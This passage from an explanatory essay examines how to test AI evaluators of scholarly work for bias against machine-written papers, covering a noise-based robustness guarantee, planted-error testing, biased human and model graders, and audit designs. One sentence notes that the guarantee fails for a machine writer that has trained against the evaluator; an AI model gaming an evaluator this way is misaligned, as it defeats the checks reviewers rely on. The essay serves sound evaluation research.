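Suppose swapping a human name for a machine name typically moves a score by 0.5 points. With $\delta = 0.01$, the left side is about 7.1, so the method would have to shrink every difference in score to about 7% of its size. A flaw that used to lower a score by 2 points would then lower it by 0.14. If the journal rescaled its cut-off to match, its verdicts would stay the same except where the noise changed them. The proof allows the noise to be arbitrarily small, so the guarantee limits how much authorship can change a score but may not reduce how many decisions it changes.

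Feuer and colleagues state that the guarantee applies only to the chosen batch and the kind of change tested. It covers an unknown bias only if that bias is no larger than the measured ones, and testers need enough samples to estimate $\Delta$ reliably.

A bias caused by the stated author can meet these conditions, because swapping the author label doesn't change the work. A bias caused by style can meet them if a rewrite preserves the argument, which someone has to check. The guarantee doesn't cover comparisons between independently written human and machine papers, because they differ in content as well as style. It also doesn't cover new work from a writer that has since trained against the evaluator. Even where the guarantee applies, the journal would still need to measure error rates, because an evaluator that gives every work the same score would satisfy it.

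### Who decides which works are sound

Planting errors reduces the need for human graders, because the tester knows that each altered copy is flawed. The tester is less certain that the original works are sound. Suppose that, among the works graders judged sound, 5% of the human works and 10% of the machine works contain flaws that the evaluator catches. If the evaluator also wrongly rejects 10% of the truly sound works from each source, its measured false rejection rates will be 14.5% for human works and 19% for machine works. It will look stricter toward machine works because the graders missed more flaws in them.

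The graders may also be biased. Leysen and colleagues cite a study of real peer review by Sharma, Joachims and Dean, in which human reviewers gave weak papers lower ratings when they contained detectable chatbot text, but did not mark down strong papers for it. If the text caused the lower ratings, those reviewers penalised flaws more heavily in machine prose. An evaluator that copied them would score well on agreement with the graders even though it was stricter toward flaws in machine prose.

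Hiding the labels from graders helps, but they can still react to style. In *The human-authorship halo*, people who saw no labels slightly favoured the machine's versions, but their choices alone can't show whether those versions were better imitations or just written in a style they liked.

Using models as graders doesn't remove the problem either. Zubeldia and colleagues had three models from different companies decide whether each review had identified a planted error. All three agreed in 93.5% of cases, but models can share a bias, and the researchers compared the models' decisions with a human annotator's on only one paper. Matching a review to a known error is at least a narrower task than judging a whole paper.

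Where possible, the journal should use checks that don't depend on taste, such as a proof checker, a program's tests or a recalculation from the original data. For other work, it can require graders to identify a specific error and have someone else verify it. It can also audit the graders by giving them the same arguments in human and machine prose, with and without planted errors. No grader should see more than one version of an argument, since recognising it could affect the later verdict.
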